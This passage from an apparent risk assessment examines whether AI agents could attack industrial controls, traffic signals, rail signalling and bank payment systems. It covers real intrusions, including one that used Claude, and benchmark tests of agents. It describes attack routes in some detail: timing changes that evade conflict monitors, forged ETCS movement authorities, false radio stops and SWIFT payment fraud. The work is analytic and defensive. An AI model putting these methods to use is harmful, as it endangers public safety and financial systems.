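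The same paper describes an earlier test against a heat pump manufacturer's systems. CAI found exposed password files, cracked the passwords and showed that it could change heating settings remotely. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say at one point that it did this without human intervention but elsewhere call the test semi-autonomous, so it is unclear how much people contributed. More than 120 days after the first warning, the company had still not fixed the weaknesses.

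### New capabilities or cheaper attacks

Dragos and the US agencies seem to disagree about what AI adds to attacks on industrial control systems (ICS). After studying the Monterrey case, Dragos concluded that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". It also had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. A few months later, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working exploit scripts for these systems.

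Dragos and the agencies can both be right, because an attack can become much easier without becoming new. A script that exploits a known flaw in a PLC may be the first that a less skilled attacker has had, even though an expert could have written it. Dragos found that Claude had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, and it expects attackers to need less knowledge of OT as models improve. The agencies described attackers working from public information and known weaknesses, which is consistent with Dragos's view that the techniques are familiar.

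The size of the saving is still uncertain. The agencies published no measurements to support the word "dramatically". The saving may be small or even negative for a difficult job, as Forescout's researchers conceded about their PLC exploit, but it is probably much larger for a simple script that uses a controller's own protocol.

Dragos's conclusion may also soon be out of date. It rests on real investigations up to the spring of 2026, and the Monterrey attacker used models that are now several releases old. The closest thing to a counterexample is the protective relay in Booz Allen's factory, where the model devised a possible attack from the device's behaviour without any documentation. A skilled engineer could have done the same, so this is not clearly a new capability.

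An attacker needs no new techniques to break into a PLC that is on the internet with its default password. For a state that already employs industrial engineers, AI mainly saves time. It makes a bigger difference to attackers like the one in Monterrey, who showed little knowledge of OT and relied on Claude to recognise the gateway.

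## Road traffic signals

An attacker who takes over a traffic signal's controller can cause long queues and delay ambulances, but a separate device in the roadside cabinet normally prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting green lights at the same time. Researchers have changed real signals remotely, mostly by exploiting missing login checks and unchanged default passwords. There seems to be no published test of an AI agent on traffic signal equipment.

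### Inside a signal system

At each junction on Harbour Transit's line, detectors register waiting vehicles. Most are video cameras or wire loops buried in the road. A controller in the roadside cabinet uses their reports to decide which traffic to let through and for how long. Electronic switches then send power to the right lamps. This equipment changes slowly. The *ATC Cybersecurity Standard ConOps v01.02 Walkthrough Workbook* (2023), a draft from the US Institute of Transportation Engineers, notes that American agencies were still buying new controllers based on 1980s technology.

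The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, separate hardware that checks the lamps against a list of permitted combinations. If it detects a combination not on the list, it overrides the controller and makes the signals flash. Many cabinets have other devices, such as receivers that give priority to ambulances and trams, and each is another possible entry point for an attacker.

Fibre, mobile networks or radio connect the cabinets to the city's central management software. Controllers typically follow a schedule of timing plans, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from a regional planning body in Kansas City. In some areas, operators can switch to a different plan after a crash, and in more advanced systems a computer chooses the plan. A controller stores its own plans, so it can usually keep working if the connection fails.

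### What a compromised controller can do

In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues describe taking control of signals at a real junction in Michigan, with the road agency's cooperation. They could change the lights on command, but the monitor still limited what the lights could display.

| What the attacker orders | What the monitor does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Green for two crossing roads | Overrides the controller | Flashing signals |
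| A yellow or red period that is too short | Overrides the controller | Flashing signals |
| Red in every direction | Nothing | Traffic stops |
| Very short or very long greens | Nothing | Long queues |
| Greens out of step with the next junction | Nothing | Congestion that is hard to explain |

*Effects of a compromised controller when the monitor works properly.*

An attacker can do a lot of damage without triggering the monitor by shortening green lights. Suppose a main road gets 40 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, and one car per lane crosses every two seconds. Each lane can then carry 800 cars an hour. If an attacker cuts the green to 10 seconds, the capacity falls to 200. If 600 cars an hour arrive in each lane, the queue there grows by 400 cars an hour, and an ambulance may have to wait in it.

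An attacker can also exploit the monitor by ordering two greens. The signals then flash until a technician resets the monitor at the cabinet. If this happened at 60 junctions and Harbour Transit had three technicians who each needed 40 minutes per visit, restoring all the junctions would take more than 13 hours. The attacker could trigger the fault again within seconds unless the company had cut the connection first.

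Flashing signals are safer than conflicting greens but still carry some risk. *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. The Michigan junction instead fell back to flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. Either way, drivers have to work out for themselves when to go. *MalLight* (2024), a paper on managing traffic around broken signals, cites research on driver behaviour which found that flashing does not remove the safety risk. If the signals go dark, drivers lose the flashing warning as well.

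### How the monitor could fail

The monitor's protection depends on its list of permitted combinations. In many cabinets the list is a card with soldered wires, which nobody can rewrite over a network. Some newer cabinets keep it on a removable memory device. *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* (Ning, Zhang and Remias, 2019) describes a laboratory demonstration that an attacker could defeat the protection and display green in all directions.

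An attacker would normally need to open the cabinet to change the card or memory device. In the municipality that Ning and colleagues studied, cameras covered only 275 of the 750 junctions, and nobody was monitoring the cabinets' door alarms. A key that anyone could buy opened every cabinet the researchers tested. The municipality fixed the vulnerable cabinets and alerted neighbouring counties.

A technician could also set up the list incorrectly, and the monitor would then allow a dangerous combination. The monitor cannot detect which way a lamp is pointing. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021) warns that strong winds or a crash can turn a signal so that the wrong drivers see it.

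If a poorly designed future cabinet let its controller rewrite the monitor's list, a remote attacker might be able to produce conflicting green lights. Ghena and colleagues found that software in a different kind of safety-critical machine could override its electronic safety controls. They concluded that fail-safe circuits must be completely isolated from any software an attacker might control.

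### Weaknesses in real equipment

The Michigan agency had just under 100 signals, which communicated by radio. Ghena and colleagues found that the radio traffic was unencrypted, the devices still had their factory usernames and passwords, and the controllers ran old software with a known flaw. The maker had already fixed that flaw but left the fix out of its update notes. When the researchers reported their findings, the maker replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard and "it is that standard which does not include security."

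In August 2014, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) alerted transport departments to the study in its *Cyber Security Advisory*, which also covered ways to protect the connections between control centres and roadside equipment. Similar weaknesses were still common a decade later. Florida's transport department funded tests of six controllers from different makers, reported in *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure* (Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tests found 20 vulnerabilities in the latest public software. Five of the six controllers used outdated components with publicly known flaws. Other problems included default passwords available online and web pages through which an attacker might run commands with full control of the device.

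Of the six makers, one fixed all three of its flaws in a preview release, and the researchers checked the fixes. Three others scheduled updates for the first half of 2025, although one of them gave a date for only part of the work. A fifth promised a patch for its outdated components without giving a date, and told customers to deal with other risky services themselves. The sixth never answered the report of its flaws. Updates can also be hard to install. The researchers could not get one to work from the maker's instructions and needed help from a company technician.

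Andrew Lemon of the security company Red Threat found a weakness, made public in July 2024, that let him bypass the login on a controller's web interface and change its settings, TechSpot reported. CyberMaterial's *Critical Traffic Light Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) lists severe traffic jams and forced flashing among the possible results. The controller's maker, Q-Free, now advertises newer software with encryption and secure logins, according to Traffic Technology Today, but this does not help cities that still run the old version. In the Florida study, a different Q-Free controller still had a weakness in its web interface after its latest update, and the company promised a fix by mid-2025.

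The Dutch problem will take much longer to fix. In October 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that he could turn a light green by imitating an emergency vehicle's radio request (DutchNews.nl, *Ready, steady, hack*, 2024). The weakness affects tens of thousands of older signals, while newer types use a different system. According to NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers*, the only remedy is to replace the affected equipment, which the road authorities expect to take until at least 2030. A false priority request gives one road a green light and holds the others at red, so its main effect is again delay.

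In April 2025 somebody tampered with talking crosswalk buttons at about 20 junctions in Silicon Valley. These buttons tell blind pedestrians when to wait and when to cross. The intruder replaced the messages with fake voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hernandez reported in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that Caltrans, California's transport department, had never changed the factory passwords. According to *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*, a SoylentNews repost of a WIRED article, the buttons do not record who uploads a message, and the police never identified the culprit.

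The intruder changed only the sound, not the lights, but a false message telling a blind person to cross could have been deadly. Caltrans told The Almanac that it had repaired all its affected buttons and that the supplier had upgraded the software. Mountain View Voice reported that the manufacturer withdrew its public configuration app within 48 hours and later republished it. AI may have produced the fake voices, but there is no sign that an AI agent carried out the break-in, which required somebody to visit the junctions.

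### False data from connected vehicles

Some newer signals adjust their timing using the position and speed that nearby vehicles report by radio. An attacker can influence these signals by sending false reports from a vehicle, without breaking into the controller.

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied a system developed for the US transport department. In tests at real junctions, the system had cut total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised the delay by up to 68.1%. If ordinary signals caused 100 hours of delay, the new system would reduce that to 73.4 hours, and the attack could then raise it to 123.4 hours, more than if the city had never installed the system.

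One vehicle had this much influence because of a shortcut in the planning software. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to make each plan, so it plans a limited number of steps ahead and gives first priority to minimizing the number of vehicles still waiting when the plan ends. A parked car that sends false data showing it approaching can make the computer hold a green light for it while everyone else waits. Digital certificates do not prevent this, because they confirm which device sent a message but not whether the reported position is true.

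The 68.1% was the worst case the researchers found by trying every option in simulated traffic. They also modelled a real junction, using traffic counts from an hour of video. In this model, only some vehicles had the technology, so the system had to estimate where the others were, and false reports distorted the estimate. Queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked whole approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. Chen and colleagues recommended more robust planning software, faster roadside computers and checks against road sensors.

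A similar trick has worked on real signals. The Dutch researcher Wesley Neelen posed as a cyclist over the internet and got a green light without being near the junction (NL Times, *Smart traffic lights can be manipulated*). The system did not check whether the cyclist was real. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of sending false information to the vehicles themselves, which could disrupt traffic even if every signal worked properly.

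### One cabinet or the whole city

An attacker who opens one cabinet can disrupt one junction and risks being seen, while remote access can affect many more junctions. In Michigan, the researchers needed only one point of entry to send commands to any signal on the network. SecurityWeek reported that the German company ProtectEM found a flaw that could have let an attacker switch off all of a client's traffic lights at once. Technicians would then have had to visit every controller.

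The central management system gives an attacker the same reach and more information. It shows operators where each junction is, which plan it is running and where traffic is building up. An attacker could use this to target the most important junctions, such as those around a hospital, or to make small timing changes across the city that look like bad planning. Even small changes can be costly. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study estimating that better timings at just 60 junctions could save $1.2 million a year.

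The central system may also be a more familiar target for an AI agent than a roadside controller, because its servers and staff accounts are more like the office networks in AISI's tests. Traffic equipment may also be poorly separated from the rest of a city's network. HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers*, a commentary on assessments of public agencies in California and Nevada, argues that traffic and other city equipment often stays connected to the main data centre despite segmentation.

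The monitors would still work if an attacker controlled the central system, because each one checks the lamps in its own cabinet. Staff could also disconnect the junctions and let the controllers run their stored plans. But if the attacker had also changed those plans, staff would have to restore them, perhaps by visiting each cabinet.

A cyberattack on a city can slow emergency services without affecting its traffic signals. In August 2026, Suisun City in California shut down its computer network after a cyberattack disrupted the routing of 911 calls. Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a 'state of emergency' after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026) reported that dispatchers handled calls at the county's centre instead. The newspaper reported no problems with traffic lights and did not link the attack to AI.

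### Could an AI agent do this?

*Exploring Traffic Simulation and Cybersecurity Strategies Using Large Language Models* (2025) is probably the closest published work to a test of an agent on traffic signals. It applies language models to simulated traffic and its defence, and is not evidence that an agent can take over a real controller.

Evidence from other equipment suggests that an AI agent could take over some traffic signals. Agents already exploit weaknesses such as default passwords, as they did in Booz Allen's mock factory. Attacking traffic signals may require less local knowledge than attacking a factory or a pumping station, because many American controllers follow published standards for commands and timing. An agent would still have to learn which green light serves which road, but the central software may show that on a map.

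Getting access is a bigger obstacle for an agent working alone. The Michigan and Dutch emergency-priority attacks needed radio equipment within range of a signal, and somebody had to stand near the crosswalk buttons. An agent cannot take equipment to a junction, but a person could take it there and let the agent carry out the rest of the attack.

But some controllers can be reached over the internet. Ghena and colleagues found several in 2014, and Ning and colleagues found more in 2019. Another researcher later told The Stack that he had located exposed controllers near airports, border crossings and hospitals. He said an attacker could not turn all the lights green but could make a junction very hard to cross.

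Kourtellis and colleagues knew of no traffic controller that logs unauthorised remote connections, so even a clumsy agent that gets this far might leave little trace on the device itself. Staff would quickly notice a junction stuck on red, but could take much longer to recognise slightly bad timings as an attack.

An agent could therefore probably cause congestion at some poorly protected junctions without human help, though nobody has demonstrated this. There is much less reason to think it could turn conflicting signals green at the same time, because the list of signals that may be green together is soldered onto a card, and more hacking skill would not help the agent change it.

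### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is a separate system with different protections. Controllers follow aircraft on surveillance displays and give most instructions to pilots by voice, so breaking into a control centre would not let an attacker steer a plane. Pilots can question an instruction that seems unsafe, and airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that works independently of the control centre. When a ground system fails, controllers can space aircraft further apart and hold departures, which usually causes delays and cancellations. Convincing false data could be more dangerous than a failure, because controllers might act on it before noticing anything wrong. None of the agent tests or break-ins with published details involved air traffic control, so they are poor evidence of what an agent could do there.

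## Rail signalling

Someone who breaks into a railway's computers is much more likely to stop trains than to make them collide. Signalling equipment blocks commands that would send two trains towards each other, and most of its faults turn signals red. Attackers have stopped or delayed trains in Poland, Denmark and the United States without taking over any signals. There seems to be no published test of an AI agent on signalling equipment.

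### How signals keep trains apart

A fast train can take more than a kilometre to stop, so its driver can't rely on seeing the train ahead in time. Railways therefore divide the track into sections and normally allow only one train in each section at a time.

Many railways detect trains by running a weak electric current through the rails of each section of track. While the section is empty, the current holds a relay (an electrically operated switch) closed. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signalling system treats the section as occupied. A cut wire or a power failure has the same effect. Other railways use sensors that count the axles entering and leaving each section.

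Suppose Harbour Transit's line crosses a river on a single-track bridge, and a dispatcher asks for a route from the west bank while a tram is crossing it from the east. The request goes to the interlocking, the equipment that controls the signals and the points (the movable rails that guide a tram from one track to another). The interlocking checks that the bridge is empty, that the points are locked in the right position and that no other tram has a conflicting route. The bridge is occupied, so the western signal stays red.

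An attacker who takes over the dispatcher's screen will get the same refusal, but could still hold signals at red, cancel routes or send trams to the wrong platform.

Older interlockings consist of wired relays, but many newer ones are computers. An attacker who changed the program or track data inside one of these computers might be able to remove its safety checks. Many railways also let staff bypass some checks when equipment fails, usually with extra confirmation steps, and someone with a dispatcher's account might be able to misuse this bypass.

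### Signalling by radio

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers their orders on a screen in the cab. The most important order is the movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. In ETCS level 2, a control computer called a radio block centre sends movement authorities by radio, and electronic markers between the rails, called balises, give the train its position. In level 1, balises can also transmit the movement authority.

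A computer on the train compares the train's speed with the distance it has left to travel and brakes if the driver does not. The computer cannot make the train accelerate. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) reports that Belgium and Luxembourg have fully adopted the European Rail Traffic Management System, but that it covers less than 1% of Germany's network.

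Many metros use a different radio system without fixed sections. Each train continuously reports its position, and a trackside computer keeps the next train a safe distance behind. A metro train travelling at 72 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, and the system adds a margin for error. If the train ahead were 300 metres behind its reported position, the following train could brake too late.

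### Why safe trains may not run

Fail-safe design protects passengers by stopping trains when information is missing, which makes the service easier to disrupt. At 10:30 p.m. on June 23, 2026, a fault in the railway radio network halted trains across Germany. Engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes, and most services were running again before 1 a.m., according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). There was no evidence of a cyberattack. Little German track uses ETCS, so the trains probably stopped because staff could no longer communicate safely, not because movement authorities failed to arrive.

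ETCS can react similarly. One optional setting brakes a train that does not detect a balise where it expects one, and another brakes a train that loses radio contact for too long. Both settings turn a possible accident into a delay, but they also let an attacker stop a train by blocking the balise or radio signal.

Darowski and colleagues modelled 191 ways of attacking the European system and rated each by its difficulty and possible damage.

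| Protections | Mixed ETCS levels | Level 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory measures | 68 | 35 |
| Optional measures and 5G radio added | 48 | 25 |
| The researchers' own proposals added | 27 | 9 |

*Attack paths with a "very high" risk rating, out of 191.*

Level 2 reduces the risk because its balises mostly report location, so a false one can do less harm. The last nine attack paths would disrupt service by jamming radio signals or flooding computers with traffic. They keep the top rating because they are fairly easy to carry out and could stop a whole line.

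The totals are only a rough guide because they come from a model on paper, with no tests on trains, and one weakness can appear in several attack paths. Darowski and colleagues also left out interlockings, which are probably the most important barrier to a collision.

Fail-safe design works less well against false information that looks valid. A missing balise can trigger the brakes, but a fake one might gradually mislead a train about its position until it passes its stopping point. Researchers have proposed that trains also brake when they detect an unexpected balise. Forging a balise would still normally require someone to work beside the track.

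Stopping trains also creates risks. Passengers stuck in a tunnel may climb out onto the track. Staff may have to move trains by spoken instruction, with fewer automatic checks to catch a mistake.

### Emergency brakes that anyone can trigger

Polish railways have a radio function, called radio-stop, that triggers the emergency brakes on nearby trains. It is meant for staff who see danger ahead, and it does not check who is sending the signal.

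Over a weekend in August 2023, people sent false emergency signals to trains in several parts of Poland. The first reported signals delayed more than 20 trains in the north-west overnight from Friday to Saturday. By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, 25 more passenger trains stopped in four provinces, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

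Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) describes the arrest of two men, one a police officer, over three of the signals. Staff radios had also played the Russian anthem, and a deputy interior minister saw the disruption as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik said a prank was more likely. It also objected to the word "cyberattack", because nobody had needed to break into a system and the instructions were public.

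The railway operator said passengers had been in no danger, although prosecutors charged the two men with causing an imminent danger to traffic. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that the operator also stressed that radio-stop was not part of rail traffic control. The signalling could therefore keep working while trains were stopped.

A flaw in American trains (CVE-2025-1727) is potentially more dangerous because an attack might not leave the train in a safe state. A device on the last car exchanges data with the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear, but it cannot reliably verify that a command came from its own locomotive. CISA's federal advisory, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), warns that an attacker could cause a sudden stop or make the brakes fail.

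Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited in the advisory, has said he first raised the problem in 2012. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the industry had known about it for 20 years. The flaw is in the shared radio protocol, so no manufacturer can fix it alone, and Siemens has no software fix planned. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and protocols. According to press reports in 2025, the replacement was expected to start in 2026 or 2027, but the advisory gives no date.

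CISA knew of no attacks using this flaw when it last updated the advisory in September 2025. An attacker has to be within radio range of the train and cannot exploit the flaw over the internet.

### Forging a movement authority

A false movement authority could be far more dangerous than a false emergency stop, because it might send a train into an occupied section. ETCS therefore attaches an authentication code to each movement authority. The sender calculates this code from the message and a secret key, and the train repeats the calculation to check that the message is genuine.

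*An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) describes a weakness in that check. ERTMS is the wider European system that includes ETCS. There are 2⁶⁴ possible codes, or about 18 billion billion, so two different messages will occasionally share one. Using messages they had generated themselves, not a real train, the researchers showed that an attacker who recorded such a match could use it to forge a movement authority.

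The main practical limit is how much traffic the attacker has to record. With *M* messages under one key, the chance of a match is roughly *M*² / (2 × 2⁶⁴), as long as that chance is small. Reaching 1% takes about 610 million messages, or 19.5 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. A train sending 10 kilobits a second would need about six months to produce that much. The paper gives 23 days, apparently because kilobits were treated as kilobytes. Trains usually get a new key when they start up or move to another radio block centre's area, so even 23 days under one key is unrealistic.

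An attacker could improve the odds by recording traffic from many trains at once. Chothia and colleagues considered a country the size of the United Kingdom, with 4,000 trains a day and keys that last ten hours. An attacker who monitored all of its train control traffic would have a 1% chance of finding a match within 45 days and about a 50% chance within eight years. The error in the single-train figure does not affect these estimates.

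Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, agreed that such monitoring was possible in theory but thought it would be easier to break into the centre that manages the keys or to bribe staff. That seems right, so the mathematical weakness was probably never the railway's most urgent security problem.

The researchers suggested changing the key after 4,496 messages. An attacker who monitored 5,000 sessions a day for a year would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a match. At the data rate they assumed, a train would need a new key about every two minutes. They also recommended moving to a stronger code, although that would mean updating trains and control centres together.

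A later standard offers a more complete fix, but only for trains with new radios. *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023), a specification from the signalling manufacturers' group UNISIG, adds TLS, the encryption that also protects web traffic. It leaves the old authentication code in place for ETCS messages sent over the existing 2G-based data network. The *Migration Guideline* (2026) from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, confirms that ETCS uses TLS only over 5G.

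Emergency stop orders in ETCS do not need a message authentication code. The designers made it much easier to stop a train than to tell one to go, as with the radio-stop system in Poland.

### Stopping trains from an office

Railways also depend on ordinary software, and losing it can stop trains even if the signals work. On October 29, 2022, trains run by DSB, Denmark's largest train operator, stopped for several hours after an attack on Supeo, a software supplier. Supeo had shut down its servers as a precaution, which disabled an app that drivers used to check speed limits and track works. Without the app, DSB could not run its trains safely.

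The attackers do not seem to have reached any railway equipment, and the immediate damage came from the supplier's response. A break-in can therefore stop trains even if the intruder does not plan or understand that effect.

A ransomware attack on December 19, 2024 disrupted communications in the control centre for Pittsburgh's light-rail line. Vellucci (2024), in *Pittsburgh Regional Transit discloses ransomware attack*, reported that dispatchers briefly could not track the vehicles. The Record cited local reports of delays of more than 20 minutes. Trains were running normally by the following Monday, but the customer service centre still could not process discount cards for older people and children.

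Pittsburgh is probably the closest real case to Harbour Transit. If its dispatchers lost their map, the interlocking would still prevent two trams from being on the bridge at once. But the dispatchers might not know which tram had broken down or where to send a replacement, and would have to ask drivers by radio.

Attacks on transport operators can be expensive even when trains keep running. ITPro's *‘Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights’* (2026) reports that an attack on Transport for London cost about £29 million. All 28,000 employees had to visit an office to reset their passwords.

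A long stoppage would cost far more. In a study for the British government, which ITPro also describes, KPMG estimated that a week of disruption from a major attack on the rail network could cost £1.8 billion. Nearly £1.4 billion of that would be lost output in the wider economy, while the direct cost to Network Rail would be about £123 million.

Physical sabotage can also stop trains on a large scale, though a saboteur has to visit the sites and risks arrest. In September 2026, suspected sabotage at about 30 locations caused signalling failures across much of the Netherlands, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026).

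### What AI would change

AI would add little to the Polish and American radio attacks. The hard part is getting a transmitter close enough to a train, and in Poland the instructions were already public.

AI would matter more in an attack that starts in an office, because agents have already broken into company networks and searched them for passwords. In September 2026, the security company Wiz reported that its AI scanning had found a way into a rail operator's administration systems. *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the scanning as part of an effort to help organisations with few security resources. Access to administration systems does not give an attacker control of signals, but the Danish and Pittsburgh cases show that an attacker may not need that control.

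Understanding the signalling is harder. Most of the European specifications are public but spread over many documents, and Darowski and colleagues had to work hard to piece them together. Language models are good at that kind of reading. Interlockings would be harder to understand, because their designs are often private and differ from site to site.

The nearest public test, *CritBench* (2026), gives agents tools for reading industrial network traffic and sending commands to simulated electrical substation equipment. Electric railways need substations, so these skills are relevant to stopping trains. But the agents receive ready-made functions for the industrial protocols, and an attacker might have to build equivalent tools for a railway. The benchmark also does not test whether an agent could make an interlocking accept an unsafe route.

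An agent could probably stop trains at a poorly protected operator by disabling computers that dispatchers or drivers need. To cause a collision, it would probably have to corrupt an interlocking or make a train accept false information, and do so before a driver or dispatcher noticed. Nobody has publicly shown an agent doing either on railway equipment.

In December 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI jointly warned that advances in AI could undermine current encryption. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, which reports the warning, names the rail network among the infrastructure most exposed but does not describe a new attack on train control. The NCSC wants organisations with high-value data or critical systems to move to stronger encryption by January 2031. Chothia and colleagues earlier cited an estimate that, by 2030, attackers could break the stronger of the two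 ciphers behind the ETCS authentication code by trying every key.

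## Banks and payment systems

An AI agent that breaks into a bank still has to get money out. Banks cap, check, delay and sometimes reverse payments, so thieves have had to understand those procedures and launder what they took. Cryptocurrency has fewer such controls and is the only part of finance where researchers have measured in dollars how much AI agents could steal.

### The layers of a bank

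Suppose Harbour Transit pays $40,000 to a company that repairs its trams. A clerk enters the payment on the bank's website. The bank checks the clerk's login and passes the order to its core ledger, the database that records each customer's balance. If the repair company uses another bank, Harbour Transit's bank sends that bank a message through a network such as SWIFT, which carries payment instructions but holds no money. The two banks then settle the debt, often by moving money between their accounts at the central bank.

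What an attacker gains depends on which system they reach. A stolen customer login gives access to that customer's money, up to the customer's limits. Control of staff computers gives access to documents and perhaps to the accounts of people who approve payments. An attacker who can alter the core ledger could invent balances, and one who can send interbank messages can order payments in the bank's name. Central-bank settlement systems are harder to reach, but they carry out orders that look valid, so an attacker may only need to control an institution that is allowed to send them. Many small banks rent their ledger or payment connection from a supplier, and a break-in at the supplier can be as bad as one at the bank.

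Ledgers and payment software are harder for AI agents to attack than a bank's website or office network, because their code is usually private. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) predicts that this protection will erode quickly.

Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI agent against a realistic bank network with a working ledger, payment approvals and fraud staff. AISI's Zero Energy range is a reasonable stand-in for a bank's office network, but not for a bank's payment controls.

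An attack on a bank can also do different kinds of harm. A theft moves money to someone else, while an outage stops customers from paying but leaves their balances intact. Corrupted records may be the worst, because the bank can no longer be sure who owns what. If an attacker had been changing ledger entries for three weeks, last night's backup would contain false entries too, and staff would have to rebuild the accounts from older copies and other banks' records.

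Pakistan's cyber emergency team, NCERT, warned in November 2026 of a milder attack that changes the balances customers see but leaves the core records correct. UA.News' *NCERT warns banks and infrastructure operators about AI cyberattacks* lists a mismatch between the two among the warning signs. No money would move, but customers who saw an empty account might rush to withdraw any money they had elsewhere.

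### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, attackers tried to steal about $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and succeeded in stealing $81 million. They had prepared for about a year. According to a 2018 US criminal complaint, which attributes the attack to hackers working for North Korea, they emailed bank staff in early 2015 while posing as a job applicant, and some of the bank's computers tried to download the attached file. The attackers eventually reached the machines connected to SWIFT. In May 2015, accomplices opened accounts under false names at a bank branch in Manila.

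The attackers sent their payment orders on a Thursday evening. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, Sunday is a day off in New York, and that Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Their malware also interfered with the printer that produced a paper record of SWIFT messages, so staff in Dhaka took longer to notice the orders.

The attackers ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars, to make 35 payments. The Fed first rejected the orders because they were missing information, so the attackers corrected and resent them. Five payments, worth $101 million, went through. The Fed held back the other 30, worth $850 million, mostly by luck. One reason was that the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. One of the five payments, $20 million for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka,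 was returned after a bank handling the transfer queried a misspelling in the recipient's name.

The remaining $81 million reached the Manila accounts. Accomplices moved most of it through a money-transfer company and into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. Investigators recovered about $15 million.

Besides breaking into the network, the attackers therefore had to know how to write a valid payment order, when nobody would be at work, and which records to suppress. An AI agent could probably do much of this today, since it can read message formats and compare holiday calendars. It would have more trouble opening bank accounts with false papers or carrying cash into a casino. AI is likely to make the procedural knowledge easier to get well before it can replace the accomplices who handle those physical tasks.

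### Attacks through suppliers

On July 31, 2024, India's national payments body disconnected C-Edge Technologies, which supplies banking systems to small banks, after a ransomware attack. Customers of about 300 cooperative and rural banks lost access to the country's retail payment systems until the payments body restored the connection the next day. The banks handled only about 0.5% of India's payment volume, according to press reports at the time. The payments body cut the connection to stop the attack from spreading, so the outage was partly the result of a precaution, as in the Danish rail stoppage of 2022.

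On June 30, 2025, attackers stole money through C&M Software, a company in Brazil that connected smaller financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment service. The attackers used valid logins to send false payment orders, which drew on the reserve accounts that those institutions held at the central bank. They did not target customers' own accounts. Police said that one institution, BMP, had lost R$541 million (about $100 million). Estimates of the total loss range from around R$800 million to more than R$1 billion.

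The central bank received the orders through an approved connection, so the attackers didn't have to break into it. Police arrested a C&M employee and said the attackers had paid him about R$15,000 ($2,750) for his login and for later running commands for them. In the lender thefts that CERT-In described in October 2026, the attackers had also obtained the means to issue valid orders.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimates that one full AI attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000. That now looks high, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. The bulletin's lowest figure, $50 to $100 with cheap models, is the price of the tokens and does not mean that those models would succeed. Access to a payment supplier can cost very little compared with what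 an attacker can steal through it.

### Controls that act after a break-in

Banks expect some intruders and dishonest employees to get as far as ordering a payment. Several controls apply after that point.

| Control | What it does | Effect on an automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Cap single payments and daily totals | Strong, if the attacker cannot change the cap |
| Dual approval | Requires a second person to confirm | Strong, if that person checks by another route |
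| Fraud detection | Holds unusual payments | As fast as the attacker, but open to imitation |
| Reconciliation | Compares the bank's records with others' | Reveals a theft, often hours later |
| Reversal | Recalls or freezes money already sent | Weakens as the thief moves the money on |

*Controls on payments after a break-in.*

Limits work well against an agent because its speed doesn't help it get around them. If Harbour Transit's bank lets at most $2 million a day leave a group of accounts and compares its records every morning, a thief can take about $2 million before staff find out, whether a person or an agent sends the orders. Splitting the theft into thousands of small payments gets around a cap on single payments, but not one on the daily total. An agent with an administrator's rights might raise the cap, so the bank has to enforce it in a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

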